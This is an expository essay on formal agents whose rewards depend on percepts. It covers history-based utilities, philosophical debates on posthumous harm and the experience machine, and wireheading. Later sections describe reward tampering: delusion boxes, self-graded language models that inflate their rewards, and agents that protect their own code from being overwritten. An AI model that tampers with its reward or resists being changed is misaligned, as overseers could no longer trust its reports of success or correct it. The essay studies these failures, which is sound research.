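Kosoy also describes a model that allows self-sacrifice. It contains many "dead" states, which all produce the same death observation but have different rewards. The state in which the robot is dead and the person alive can then be worth more than the state in which both are dead. She considers it a serious drawback that the agent is no longer guaranteed to learn what those states are worth. This solution also requires dropping premise 1, since the reward depends on something other than percepts.

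### Rewarding the robot before it dies

Another reply is that, since percepts stop at death, a designer could reward the robot before it dies. Just before dying, a robot that steps in front of the person sees bullets coming towards it, while a robot that destroys itself in a corner sees a wall. If the designer attached a reward of 9 to seeing the bullets and 2 to seeing the wall, the robot would shield the person. The argument does not rule this out, because it applies only to futures with the same percepts before death.

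But the robot will do the same whenever it expects to see that image. Suppose that a minute ago it saw a second gunman behind the person, so the person has only a 20% chance of surviving even if the robot shields them. The bullets look the same as before, so the reward is still 9, and the robot sacrifices itself even though the person will probably die.

A history-based utility can handle this case because the history includes the robot's earlier sighting of the second gunman. It can assign 9 to a history that ends with the robot shielding the person from one gunman, and 2 to a history with two gunmen.

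A designer can do this for every history at once. Start with a state-based utility $U$, such as 1 for each year in which the person is alive. For each history $h$, work out how likely every state of the world is, and store the average:

$$\tilde{u}(h) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid h)\,U(s).$$

If the history ends in death, the designer also stores the expected utility of the years that follow. In the original case with one attacker, a history that ends with shielding gets 9 and one that ends with self-destruction gets 2. A robot that stays back gets 1 for each year in which it sees the person alive, for an expected total of 2. These scores match those of the state-based utility, although $\tilde{u}$ takes only actions and percepts as input. Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI allows ended histories to have their own utilities, so it can include scores like these.

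The agreement holds because averaging the true utilities within each history and then over histories gives the same result as averaging them all at once. Kosoy makes the same conversion within her framework, replacing the true reward with its expected value given the history so far, and shows that it preserves the expected utility of every policy. An agent that maximises $\tilde{u}$ therefore chooses as well as an agent that maximises $U$ with the same beliefs.

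This is compatible with the original argument. After the robot has shielded the person, the person may still live or die. The future in which the person lives is really worth 10, and the one in which the person dies is worth 0. The robot's history is the same in both, so $\tilde{u}$ assigns each of them 9 and cannot rank them.

However, the robot only has to choose between shielding, self-destruction and staying back, not between those two futures. These choices lead to different histories because a history records the robot's actions. An average is enough to choose between actions, even though it doesn't match any individual outcome.

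In *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, Mennen (2012) objected that the utility function in an earlier history-based version of AIXI "still only takes what the agent can see". This is also true of $\tilde{u}$, but its input does not have to include the person's fate because the designer has already accounted for that fate in the output.

### What the conversion does to regret

Although the conversion preserves expected utility, Kosoy points out that it does not preserve Bayesian regret, which measures how much an agent loses by not knowing its environment from the start. To calculate it, one compares the agent's policy $\pi$ with a reference agent that knows the true environment $\mu$, and averages the difference over the environments that the agent considers possible:

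$$\text{regret}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\bigl[\,V^*_\mu - V^\pi_\mu\,\bigr].$$

Here $V^\pi_\mu$ is the value of the agent's policy in environment $\mu$, and $V^*_\mu$ is the highest value that any policy could achieve there.

Suppose the attackers will come through either the left door or the right door, with equal probability. The robot can block only one door, and will die doing so. If it blocks the correct door, the person lives for ten years. Otherwise, the person dies at once. If the robot has to guess, the person lives for five years on average. The reference agent knows which door to block, so the person lives for ten years, and the regret is five years.

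If the stored averages replace the true utility, blocking either door has a value of 5, because a history that ends with the robot blocking a door contains no information about where the attackers actually came from. The reference agent still knows the correct door, but it also gets 5 for either choice, so the regret is now 0. In Kosoy's words, the reference agent "still pretends not to know the true environment" when the reward is computed.

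The robot's choices are no worse than before. If it could first check a camera that showed the attackers approaching, it would do so, because a history that includes the sighting has a stored value of 10 for blocking the correct door. However, a regret of 0 no longer means that the agent lost nothing through ignorance, since knowing the correct door would have added an expected five years to the person's life.

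Researchers often prove that an agent learns well by showing that its regret stays below some bound or becomes small relative to the total reward at stake. A proof that calculates regret from the stored averages could be correct and still leave out losses that the designer cares about. Kosoy therefore argues that regret analysis has to use the true reward, even if the agent does not perceive it.

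### Where the numbers come from

The conversion also makes the reward function more complex. The goal "the person is alive" is short to describe, at least for an agent whose model already contains the person, but the stored utility has to include a number for every history. With three actions and two possible images at each step, there are $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, histories of ten steps. Kosoy notes that a generic learning algorithm might need much more computation as a result, because it would not exploit the special form of this function.

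We could describe those 60 million numbers far more briefly as the output of a procedure that uses a model of the world to estimate, from each history, how likely the person is to be alive. But this description includes the world model, so we still need one even when we write the goal as a function of histories.

Storing the averages also mixes the goal with the beliefs used to calculate them. Suppose engineers discover that the robot's body stops far fewer bullets than they thought, so that shielding gives the person only a 10% chance. If the robot has a state-based goal, they only need to correct its model. It will then value shielding at 1 and staying back at 2, and will stay back. If it has a stored utility, they must also recalculate the stored values, because correcting the model leaves the 9 in the utility function.

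Evidence that reaches the robot through its own percepts is less of a problem. The stored utility covers every history, including those in which the robot sees bullets pass through another robot's body. But the numbers for those histories are only as good as the beliefs the designer used to calculate them.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) points out that a dualistic agent's reward function ultimately depends on its own actions and observations, even if the agent cares about things it does not observe. Agents with different bodies can therefore have reward functions with different inputs, which makes it hard to define what it means for them to have the same goal. A guard robot with a camera and one with a microphone may both be built to keep the same person alive, but a reward function defined on the first robot's histories cannot be applied to the second's. *Infra-Bayesian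 physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) replaces the dualistic picture and allows utility functions that depend on unobservable things.

We learn almost nothing about an agent's goal from the fact that a history-based utility can reproduce its self-sacrifice. Kosoy remarks that if rewards may depend on the history, it is easy to construct one that makes any given policy optimal, whatever the agent believes. For example, the reward could be 1 whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes. With a reward of this kind, a robot that destroyed itself every time it saw a red car could be optimal.

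*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* reaches a similar conclusion by considering how an observer could explain an agent's behaviour. In its example, a woman also called Alice has a utility function over the environment and is willing to die for a loved one. An observer could also explain her behaviour without mentioning the loved one's survival, by supposing that she gets immense utility from the act of saving them when she believes they are in danger.

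The post's case for the environment-based description is that it is simpler. The alternative needs a special clause for the rescue, and others for her refusal to enter a perfect virtual reality or take drugs that would directly alter her internal state. Simplicity is a reasonable basis for guessing an agent's goal, but to find out what the agent is really maximising, one would have to look at how it makes its decisions.

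A designer still has to find the right numbers. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note on his work with Hutter, Wyeth says he does not imagine it is easy to write down a safe and useful utility function for variants of AIXI. Their framework allows a designer to assign the 9 but does not show how to arrive at it.

The original argument therefore holds only as a claim about where the values come from. A designer can encode self-sacrifice as a utility over histories, but the values have to come from a model of the world that includes what happens after the agent's death. That model need not be inside the robot. Trainers could run the attack in a simulator, let the simulated robot die, and score each run by whether the simulated person lived. The resulting policy might shield a real person without representing that person's future. But if the robot meets an attack that the trainers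 did not anticipate, its own model has to include the person so that it can work out what its death would achieve.

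## Philosophical arguments about death, change and what one never experiences

Long before there were formal models of agents, philosophers asked whether anything that happens after a person's death can matter to that person. The Greek philosopher Epicurus thought that nothing could. He wrote in his *Letter to Menoeceus* that death is of no concern to us because all good and evil lie in sensation, which ends with death.

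Much of the later debate is about his premise that only what a person experiences can be good or bad for them. A perception-based reward is the formal counterpart of this premise. The letter leaves out several steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) fills in roughly as follows:

1. Only pleasant and painful experiences are good or bad for a person in themselves.
2. Anything else is good or bad for a person only if it makes them have such experiences.
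3. Being dead is not an experience and does not make anyone have one.
4. Being dead is therefore neither good nor bad for the person who has died.

Dying can still be bad on this view, if it hurts.

Epicurus also stresses a separate point, that the dead no longer exist. Heathwood (2026), in *Posthumous Harm*, distinguishes two principles. Under the Experience Requirement, something can benefit or harm people only if it affects what they experience. Under the Existence Requirement, an event can be bad in itself for a person at a given time only if the person exists at that time. Someone may reject the first principle but accept the second, and so still believe that nothing can harm the dead.

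### What death takes away

The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1970) replied in *Death* that if death is bad, it is because of the life it takes away, not because of what being dead is like. His objection is to step 2, which overlooks the harm of missing something good. A person who is unconscious during a joyous occasion loses something, even though she feels no pain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. Had she lived, she would have had 25 good years followed by five bad ones. If each good year counts as +1 and each bad year as −1, her death leaves her 20 points worse off than living on would have. If the 25 years would have been bad and the last five good, it leaves her 20 points better off.

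This reply is compatible with the idea that only experiences count. In *What is your life worth?*, Broome (2008) argues that Epicurus's own hedonism implies that death normally harms you, though "it harms you at no time". The harm lies in a comparison between two whole lives, and such comparisons need not have a date. Nagel illustrates this in a footnote by noting that Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV and asking when.

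A hedonist therefore has a good reason to avoid death, but no self-interested reason to prefer one outcome after death to another. The same is true of the guard robot that scores a point for each year it sees the person alive.

The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, argued that nobody minds not having existed before birth, so nobody should mind not existing after death. Nagel answered that a person who dies could have lived longer, whereas anyone born much earlier would have been someone else. He was not fully satisfied with this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers another answer, that people have projects they want to continue and nobody can plan for their own past. This explains why a planner would care more about the time after death than about the time before birth.

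Another objection is that missing out on something good is not always a harm. Suppose someone is about to give you a winning lottery ticket but has a stroke and dies first. Your life goes much worse than it would have, yet it sounds odd to say that the stroke harmed you. Nagel admits that he needs some limit on how remote a possibility can be for its loss to count as a misfortune. A planner doesn't need that limit, because it only has to compare how things would go under each option.

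### Betrayal and the experience machine

Nagel's other examples challenge step 1. Suppose a man's friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, but are always polite to his face, and he never suffers as a result. If only experiences count, nothing bad has happened to him. But Nagel argues that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed, so the betrayal must have been bad before anyone discovered it.

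Some philosophers still accept the Experience Requirement. Shelly Kagan, whom Heathwood quotes, asks how something could benefit a person "if it never 'touches' her". It is also hard to imagine a betrayal with no effects at all. Real betrayals tend to lead to colder greetings and fewer invitations, and these effects may partly explain our reaction to Nagel's case.

In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would believe it was all really happening. Nobody outside would need you, because everyone else could plug in too. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that something besides experience matters to them.

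Nozick then imagined a "result machine", which produces in the world any result that you would have produced. A parent who only wanted a sick child to recover could happily leave the recovery to this machine. Nozick suggested that people also want to live their lives themselves, which no machine can do for them. In 1989 he returned to the subject with the example of a man whose apparently loving family secretly detests him. The man takes pleasure in their apparent love, but he wants it to be real.

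The Philosopher's *A Closer Look at Nozick's Experience Machine* (2015) objects that refusing the machine shows what people want, not what is good for them. To infer what is good for people from what they want, Nozick would need the premise that people always want what is best for them. His 1989 text avoids this premise by claiming that a connection to reality matters whether or not we desire it. But a hedonist would deny that claim, and the thought experiment does not prove it.

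The objection does not refute the more modest conclusion that people can want things other than experiences and act on those wants. They can therefore plan for events they will never perceive, even if hedonism is the correct theory of what is good for them.

### An insurance policy

Suppose Ruth pays £300 a year for life insurance that will pay her young son £200,000 if she dies. She cannot be buying the experience of seeing him receive the money, because he will receive it only if she is dead, but she might be buying peace of mind.

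To find out, we could offer her a fake policy for £100 a year, along with a pill that makes her forget it is fake. She would feel just as secure and save £200 a year, so she should accept if she only wants to feel that her son is provided for. But if she wants him to *be* provided for, the fake is worthless to her. The pill would soon end any unease she felt while deciding, so unease is a poor explanation for turning down decades of savings.

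A will works the same way. The person who writes it can prefer that the executor follow it rather than ignore it, without expecting to see either outcome.

Some goals cannot outlast their owner like this. Joel Feinberg points out in *Harm and Self-Interest* (1977) that other people can achieve some of our goals after we die, but that most of our interests require our own involvement. Someone who wants to write an excellent book does not get what they want if another person writes one, and someone who wants to enjoy a dream house has to be there to enjoy it. Bernard Williams drew a related distinction between desires that are conditional on staying alive, such as wanting to be well fed for as long as one lives, and "categorical" desires, which are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the second kind with a father's wish for his daughter to have a good start in life. This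 desire gives him a reason to stay alive so that he can help her, but it could also give him a reason to buy insurance.

Feinberg would probably say that Ruth's policy benefits her. He thinks a loving parent can have a personal stake in a child's well-being for the child's own sake, so that harming the child also harms the parent. The political philosopher Brian Barry counted only a person's wants about themselves as part of their interests, and would say that Ruth is putting her son's interests above her own. Ruth can buy the policy on either account, though the two differ on what is good for her.

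Luper (2004), in *Posthumous harm*, connects planning more closely to self-interest, arguing that if posthumous events cannot harm us, it is irrational to care how our reputations and projects will fare after we die. This would follow if it were irrational to care about anything that does not affect one's own good, but that premise seems too strong. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease that people believe to be fatal, strongly wanting him to recover and never hearing of him again. Parfit found it implausible that the stranger's recovery would make Parfit's own life go better, but it is not irrational to want the stranger to recover.

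### Harm after death

Feinberg and George Pitcher both argued that posthumous events can harm a person, but Feinberg changed his mind about how. In the 1970s he held that a person's interests are what suffer the harm. *The interests of the dead* (2006) quotes his comparison of a dead person's interests to the debts and claims of an estate, some of which survive the owner. By 1984 he thought this view treated each interest as "a little person in its own right".

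He moved to a view like the one Pitcher defended in "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984). As Hauskeller (2017) explains, Pitcher held that posthumous events harm the "ante-mortem person", who was once alive, and not the "post-mortem person", who is dead. If someone slanders you after your death, your desire for a good name turns out to have been frustrated. According to Pitcher, you were worse off for as long as you had that desire, which was only while you were alive.

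This is meant to answer a dilemma Heathwood sets out. If the harm occurs after death, nobody exists for it to happen to. If it occurs before death, the slander seems to have caused something in the past.

Defenders of Pitcher reply that no causation is involved. Suppose Mia smokes a cigarette today and says it is her last, but smokes another in five years. The later cigarette makes it true that today's was not her last, without affecting the past. Similarly, if Zed wants cremation and his family buries him, the burial makes it true that his desire was frustrated.

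Heathwood finds this convincing, and it seems to deal with the worry about causation. But it does not establish that a frustrated desire is enough to make someone worse off. The philosopher David Velleman thinks it is not, because how well a person is doing now should not depend on their relation to the future. Ernest Partridge objected that frustrating a desire can harm a person only while they still have it. Both objections concern Zed's welfare. He can still make arrangements for his body, since he is alive when he compares cremation with burial and acts on his preference.

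### Desires that do not last

Partridge's objection also applies to the living, because people often lose desires without dying. Richard Brandt gave the example of his six-year-old son, who decided he would like to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If the son no longer wants to at fifty, his childhood wish hardly seems to count.

One way to treat Zed differently from the boy is to say that the boy wanted the ride only if he would still want it at fifty. Zed's desire has no such condition, because nobody wants cremation only if they will still want it once they are dead. Parfit also distinguished desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that are not.

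Heathwood doubts that this is enough. Suppose the boy would have insisted on the ride even if he no longer wanted it at fifty. It still seems implausible that missing the ride would be bad for the fifty-year-old. We could say instead that a past desire stops counting when a person changes their mind but not when they die. But if the son lost his desire through a blow to the head, it seems we could still ignore it.

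The distinction is useful for planning however this question is resolved, because an unconditional goal gives a planner a reason to protect that goal against change, while a goal that is conditional on its own persistence does not.

### Parfit and the Russian nobleman

A planner who expects to change may also ask whether the later person will still be the same one. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that this question matters less than people think. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) summarises his view that personal identity consists in overlapping chains of psychological connections, such as memories, projects and character traits. These connections vary in strength and weaken considerably over twenty years.

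Parfit's best-known argument that identity is not what matters in survival uses a case in which a person divides. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of your brain into a different body, and two people wake up with your memories and character. They cannot both be you, because they are two people, and there is no reason to say you are one rather than the other. Strictly speaking, then, you have not survived. But you would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and a second success can hardly be as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connection to someone in the future, whether or not that person is you.

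Not everyone accepts this. Williams thought an endless life would be desirable to someone only if the person living it were clearly still them, and if it served the aims they have now. Even if Parfit is right about survival, someone who cares only about an outcome may not mind whether their successor resembles them, as long as the successor brings the outcome about.

In Parfit's case of the nineteenth-century Russian, a young nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he says, and he tells her to think of a husband without them as a different man. In middle age he does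 ask, and she refuses. Parfit thinks she is right, because she made the promise to his earlier self, and only that self could have released her from it.

Beck finds this inconsistent. If the older man is too different to release his wife from a promise made to the younger one, then the younger one is also too different to sign away the older man's inheritance. Parfit himself holds that one self's promise cannot bind another. The wife will also have changed over twenty years, so her promise may have lost some of its force. The husband still has many of the same memories and traits he had in his youth, and she made her promise to the whole man, not just the socialist.

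These are serious objections to the claim that the wife is *obliged* to refuse, but the arrangement can work even if she isn't. It needs a legal document that takes effect by default and a wife who will in fact refuse. A private resolution would have been useless because it would have faded along with the ideals. Beck's point about the wife does reveal a practical weakness, since the plan fails if she loses her commitment too.

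It remains unclear whether the nobleman's earlier or later desires determine what is good for him. The young man's desire is explicitly unconditional, while the older man would rather keep the land. The answer seems easier in one of Nagel's examples, in which a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant, and a custodian can satisfy all his remaining desires. Nagel considers the injury a catastrophe for the adult, even though nothing is wrong by the standard of those remaining desires. The older nobleman's desires are harder to dismiss, because he is a competent adult who may have had good reasons for changing his mind. Formal models of agents that can change their own goals also have to specify whether the present or the future goals determine what counts as good.

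## How an agent can fool its own senses, and utility computed from a world model

Nozick expected most people to refuse the experience machine, but an agent with a perception-based reward would plug in, because the machine supplies everything its goal depends on. This second argument against such goals does not involve death, so it applies even to an agent that will last forever.

Suppose the attackers again come through one of two equally likely doors, but the guard robot is now bulletproof and its camera shows which door they are approaching. The person has a 90% chance of living another ten years if the robot blocks that door, but dies at once if it blocks the wrong one. The robot could also tape a photograph of the living person over its lens, but it would then have to guess which door to block.

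| Scoring rule | Leave the camera alone | Tape the photograph over the lens |
|---|---|---|
| +1 per year of seeing the person alive | 9 | 10 |
| +1 per year that the person is alive, seen or not | 9 | 4.5 |

The photograph halves the person's prospects, but a robot that scores what it sees prefers to have the photograph. Once the photograph is in place, the robot has no reason to go to either door.

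### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, gives a general model of this trick. They split the environment into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent's action also has two parts. One part acts on the inner environment, and the other is a program $d_t$ that the box runs. If the inner environment sends out the percept $e'_t$, the agent receives

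$$e_t = d_t(e'_t).$$

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau then ask what four kinds of agent would do with it.

A reward seeker such as AIXI receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each percept. It can program the box to replace that number with 1 at every step. It does not know at first that the box exists, so let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let $r$ be the average reward it would get without using the box.

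- If the agent relies on the box, it gets 1 per step with probability $p$. In the worst case it gets nothing if there is no box, so this option is worth at least $p$.
- If it ignores the box, it gets $r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not, so this option is worth at most $pr + (1-p)$.

The box is certainly the better choice when $p > pr + 1 - p$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

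If the average honest reward is 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. If the honest reward is 0.9, it has to be about 91% sure. These thresholds are conservative because the derivation uses worst-case assumptions about relying on the box and best-case assumptions about a world without one. An agent that expected 0.5 from honest work in both kinds of world would switch once $p$ passed one half. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for $p$ to be high enough for the argument to hold.

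The goal seeker gets a utility of 1 the first time its percepts match a goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. Suppose honest work would take 11 steps, and the agent assigns probability $p$ to the box producing the right percept in one step. Using the box then has an expected utility of at least $p \times 2^{-1}$, and honest work has at most $2^{-11}$, so the agent uses the box if $p$ is above $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand. A faster shortcut lowers this threshold, so the agent needs less evidence before trying it.

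The prediction seeker scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next percept. The real world will sometimes surprise it, so it programs the box to produce predictable percepts. Like the goal seeker, it blinds itself by doing so. The reward seeker only has to overwrite one number and can still see everything else, which is why Ring and Orseau find the common comparison with human drug use imperfect.

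Only the knowledge seeker mostly leaves the box alone. It wants percepts that rule out as many of its hypotheses about the world as possible, and the output of a program it wrote itself rules out very few. Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that the box's programs cannot produce random percepts, since the agent would otherwise treat an endless stream of coin tosses as new information. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. However, it would be poor at protecting people, because it might learn as much from a murder as from a rescue.

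They call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", not full theorems and proofs. The reward seeker's threshold is simple enough to check by hand. Their claim about the knowledge seeker is looser. They consider a version that already knows its true environment, and claim only that it will not use the box "consistently".

### Later proofs and experiments

Researchers often call this behaviour wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves instead of eating. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a version of the reward seeker's result. They assume that some tampering action is available in every state and always yields the maximum reward of 1, while honest work yields at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ per step. Tampering forever is then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$,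 which no policy can beat. An agent that works honestly for one step gets at most $r_{\text{task}}$ for that step and at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the next step on, so it loses at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ compared with tampering forever, whatever the discount factor.

The lemma follows almost directly from its assumptions, under which the agent can gain little reward without tampering. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* contains a similar proof, in which an agent that is unsure of the state of the world rewires its reward whatever it believes, provided that rewiring yields more than any genuine reward. Neither proof shows how readily a real learning system will find the tampering action.

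Africa and Ting tested this on two small language models that answered questions and then graded their own answers. When the grade served as the reward, one model's reward for summarising news articles rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader, its accuracy was about 0.20. Part of the inflation came from overconfidence the models already had. Their grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when the grades had no effect on the reward, and by about 0.92 when the grades set it.

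A reward that levels off once some need is met gives an agent no reason to accumulate more, but the agent still takes the easiest route to that point, which can be tampering. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested such satiating rewards in DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. The agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs when they could not tamper and in 2 of 80 when they could. In a harder task, successes fell from 20 out of 20 to none, though the researchers had predicted six.

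### When the world can rewrite the agent

So far the agent loses nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau next place the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. They compare the reward seeker with a "survival agent", whose utility is 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

Their comparison covers a special case. The agent's code can be only the original program or a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The reward seeker can fix its reward at 1 and still receive accurate information about the inner environment, including the threats in it. If the agent also knows its environment and plans optimally, then:

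1. While its code is intact, it programs the box to give a reward of 1.
2. If the world has replaced it with the simpleton, the reward is 0.
3. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code that programmed the box was the original.

This is the survival agent's utility function. Both agents also look equally far ahead, so they behave in exactly the same way.

The equivalence between the reward seeker and the survival agent depends heavily on what the simpleton does. If the replacement program also set the box to 1, the reward seeker could be overwritten without losing any reward, but the survival agent would still lose everything. The reward seeker protects its code only because the code produces the 1s. Most accidental damage would probably interrupt the supply of 1s, so the special case is less artificial than it looks. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect the same behaviour,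 in the limit, from an agent that has to learn about its environment.

The box makes the earlier problem worse for a guard robot that is not bulletproof. When the robot scored a point for each year it saw the person alive, shielding the person scored 0 and staying back scored 2. With a box, staying back scores 10, provided the robot can keep itself safe. The robot's incentive to survive is five times as strong, and its score no longer depends on whether the person lives.

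Goal seekers and prediction seekers face a dilemma because the box hides dangers they need to see. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal seeker might first find a safe place, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and only then turn on the box. If the world deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, the agent eventually stops trying that action, so it never finds out if the action later becomes harmless.

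### Dewey's utility over histories

The simplest repair is to stop treating the reward signal as the goal. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed agents that maximise a utility function over their interaction histories instead. The designer does not have to know this function in advance. The agent considers a pool of candidate functions and works out from its history $h$ how probable each one is, so a history is worth

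$$\sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\,U(h).$$

Suppose a robot is 80% sure that its job is to protect the person and 20% sure that its job is to protect a painting. If each candidate function gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, a history in which the person survives and the painting burns is worth 0.8.

Such an agent can still use a reward signal as evidence about which utility function is right. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write the observed reward as $r = d_s(\check r)$, where $\check r$ is the reward before any tampering and $d_s$ describes how the current state of the sensors affects it. If the agent has made $d_s$ return 1 for every $\check r$, the observed reward contains no information about $\check r$. The agent's history includes the action that caused this, so an agent with a good rule for weighing evidence will ignore the 1s that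 follow.

Dewey leaves that rule to the designer, who has to say what counts as evidence. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the agent cannot simply learn the rule because the true utility never appears in the data. However much data the agent has, it cannot determine from that data how the signals relate to the true utility. They add that the agent's conclusions are highly sensitive to its initial assumptions.

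If the designer already knows the goal, a fixed utility function over histories can also rule out tampering, as long as it depends on the agent's actions. The goal seeker's utility function depends only on percepts.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which an agent pushes diamonds into a goal area and gets a reward for each diamond it sees there. It sees only four squares at a time, and by visiting a special square it can stick a picture of a diamond over part of its view. The agent gets the highest reward by sticking on four pictures and walking to the goal area. A history-based reward function can prevent this by giving the agent a reward only if it steps up once, steps right once and stops, which is the correct way to push in the real diamond.

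This is the construction Kosoy mentions, which rewards the agent for following a prescribed policy. It works whenever some fixed policy reliably does the job, but a designer who can write down that policy could just install it. Designers usually want a test of whether the job is done, which the agent can find its own way to pass, and that test has to be about the diamond.

### Hibbard's model-based utility

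In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) has the agent infer the state of the world before it computes utility. He uses his dogs as an example. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen. Their happiness is one of his motives, and he judges it from his mental model rather than from anything he currently sees. If he watches a film, he updates his model of a make-believe world, but his beliefs about the dogs don't change.

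His agent proceeds in two steps. It first finds the program $q_0$ that best explains its history, by maximising $P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$, where $\rho(q)$ is the program's starting probability and is higher for shorter programs. This program has internal states that the agent does not observe. If $z$ is a possible sequence of those states, the utility of the history is

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h, z).$$

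The second step is therefore an average over everything that may really be going on, with each possibility weighted by its probability under the model. A designer could store the same kind of average for the guard robot in advance, but here the agent calculates it from a learned model, so it changes whenever the model does.

In one of Hibbard's examples, restated here with a lamp in place of his abstract variable, an agent guesses whether the lamp will be on or off at the next step. Its utility is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The lamp's state is random every fourth step and stays the same in between. The agent's percept shows the lamp's state unless the agent switches on its delusion box, which lets it choose its own percept.

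The agent first spends a training period learning how this world works. If it uses the box to change its percept for a step or two and then switches the box off, the percept returns to its earlier value. Something other than the percept must have stored that value, so the agent's model must represent the lamp itself as well as the agent's image of it.

With the box off, the agent sees the lamp and can predict its next state with certainty on three steps out of four. On the fourth it can only guess, so its average utility is

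$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.875.$$

If it leaves the box on, every prediction is a guess and the average falls to 0.5. An agent that scored itself on whether its guess matched the *percept* could use the box to get 1 every time.

In the other example, the variable that matters never appears in the percepts, so the agent has to infer it from two others that do. The usual pattern also has a 1% chance of breaking at each step. Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model leaves the box off here too, because turning it on would make the agent lose track of the pattern.

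### Why accurate senses are worth having

Hibbard's general explanation for these results is that agents of this kind need to sharpen the probabilities in the formula. That is true when the goal is to guess correctly, as in both examples, but not for every goal. Suppose the guard robot is 70% sure that the person is safe and has no way to help. If it looks, there is a 70% chance that its estimate rises to 1 and a 30% chance that it falls to 0, which averages 0.7, so it gains nothing by looking.

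Looking is useful when it can change what the robot does. In the two-door case, the working camera raises the person's expected remaining life from 4.5 years to 9, because the robot can block the right door. The photograph adds nothing to a state-based utility and only removes useful information. The agent therefore never has a reason to deceive itself, but it may have no reason to avoid doing so when the information is useless to it.

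This happens even with the lamp. The agent needs to look only once after each change, so it could run the box on the other three steps without losing any utility. Hibbard acknowledges a more extreme case, where the world is deterministic and an agent that has learned an accurate model places no further value on observing. This indifference is harmless if the model is accurate, but if it is not, the agent may have stopped collecting the percepts that would have revealed the mistake.

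Hibbard acknowledges two other limits. He gives examples but no proof for a broad class of agents. Also, the designer writes the goal before the agent learns its model, so the goal has to start as a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", that the agent later matches to something in the model. If it finds no match, the agent fails or keeps searching, and it can lose a match when the model changes. Hibbard thinks designers know enough about the physical world to write specifications that will work there.

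In his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he tries to make the specification less demanding. The agent asks the simulated people in its learned model to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1, then averages their answers, so nobody has to understand how the model represents a person's mind. But the agent still has to find the people in its model, and it relies on them to answer as real people would.

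Wyeth and Hutter have supplied some of the missing general theory. They list Hibbard's proposal among earlier suggestions and believe they are the first to rigorously define a general class of utility functions for agents like AIXI. Hibbard's utility is bounded and discounted, so it meets their continuity condition and has a best policy, but that policy may still use the box.

The formula also works when the guard robot can die. If the model represents the robot's death as an endless blank percept, the history continues, and the states $z$ still specify whether the person is alive or dead. If the model's percepts stop, the agent has to run $q_0$ past that point and add the expected utility of the states that follow.

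### Rewards computed from beliefs

Everitt and colleagues later restated Hibbard's idea in terms that fit modern learning systems. A system that plans with a predictive model usually summarises its history in a belief state $B_t$, which might be a list of probabilities or the internal activity of a neural network. A belief-based reward is a function $R(B_t)$ of that summary. The system still needs percepts to keep its beliefs tied to reality, but they are no longer a direct input to the reward.

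They analyse this with diagrams in which arrows stand for causal influence. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Such a chain shows that an incentive is possible but doesn't prove that there is one. With an ordinary reward, one chain runs from an action to the condition of the sensors, then to the percept and then to the reward, so the agent may have an incentive to tamper with its sensors.

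Belief-based rewards cannot supply information that the percepts lack, because a model trained only to predict percepts may leave out whatever never affects them. Everitt and others proved in 2017 that no agent can do well in general if the reward it sees may differ from the true one, a result cited in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026). They identified richer data about the reward channel as the way around this.

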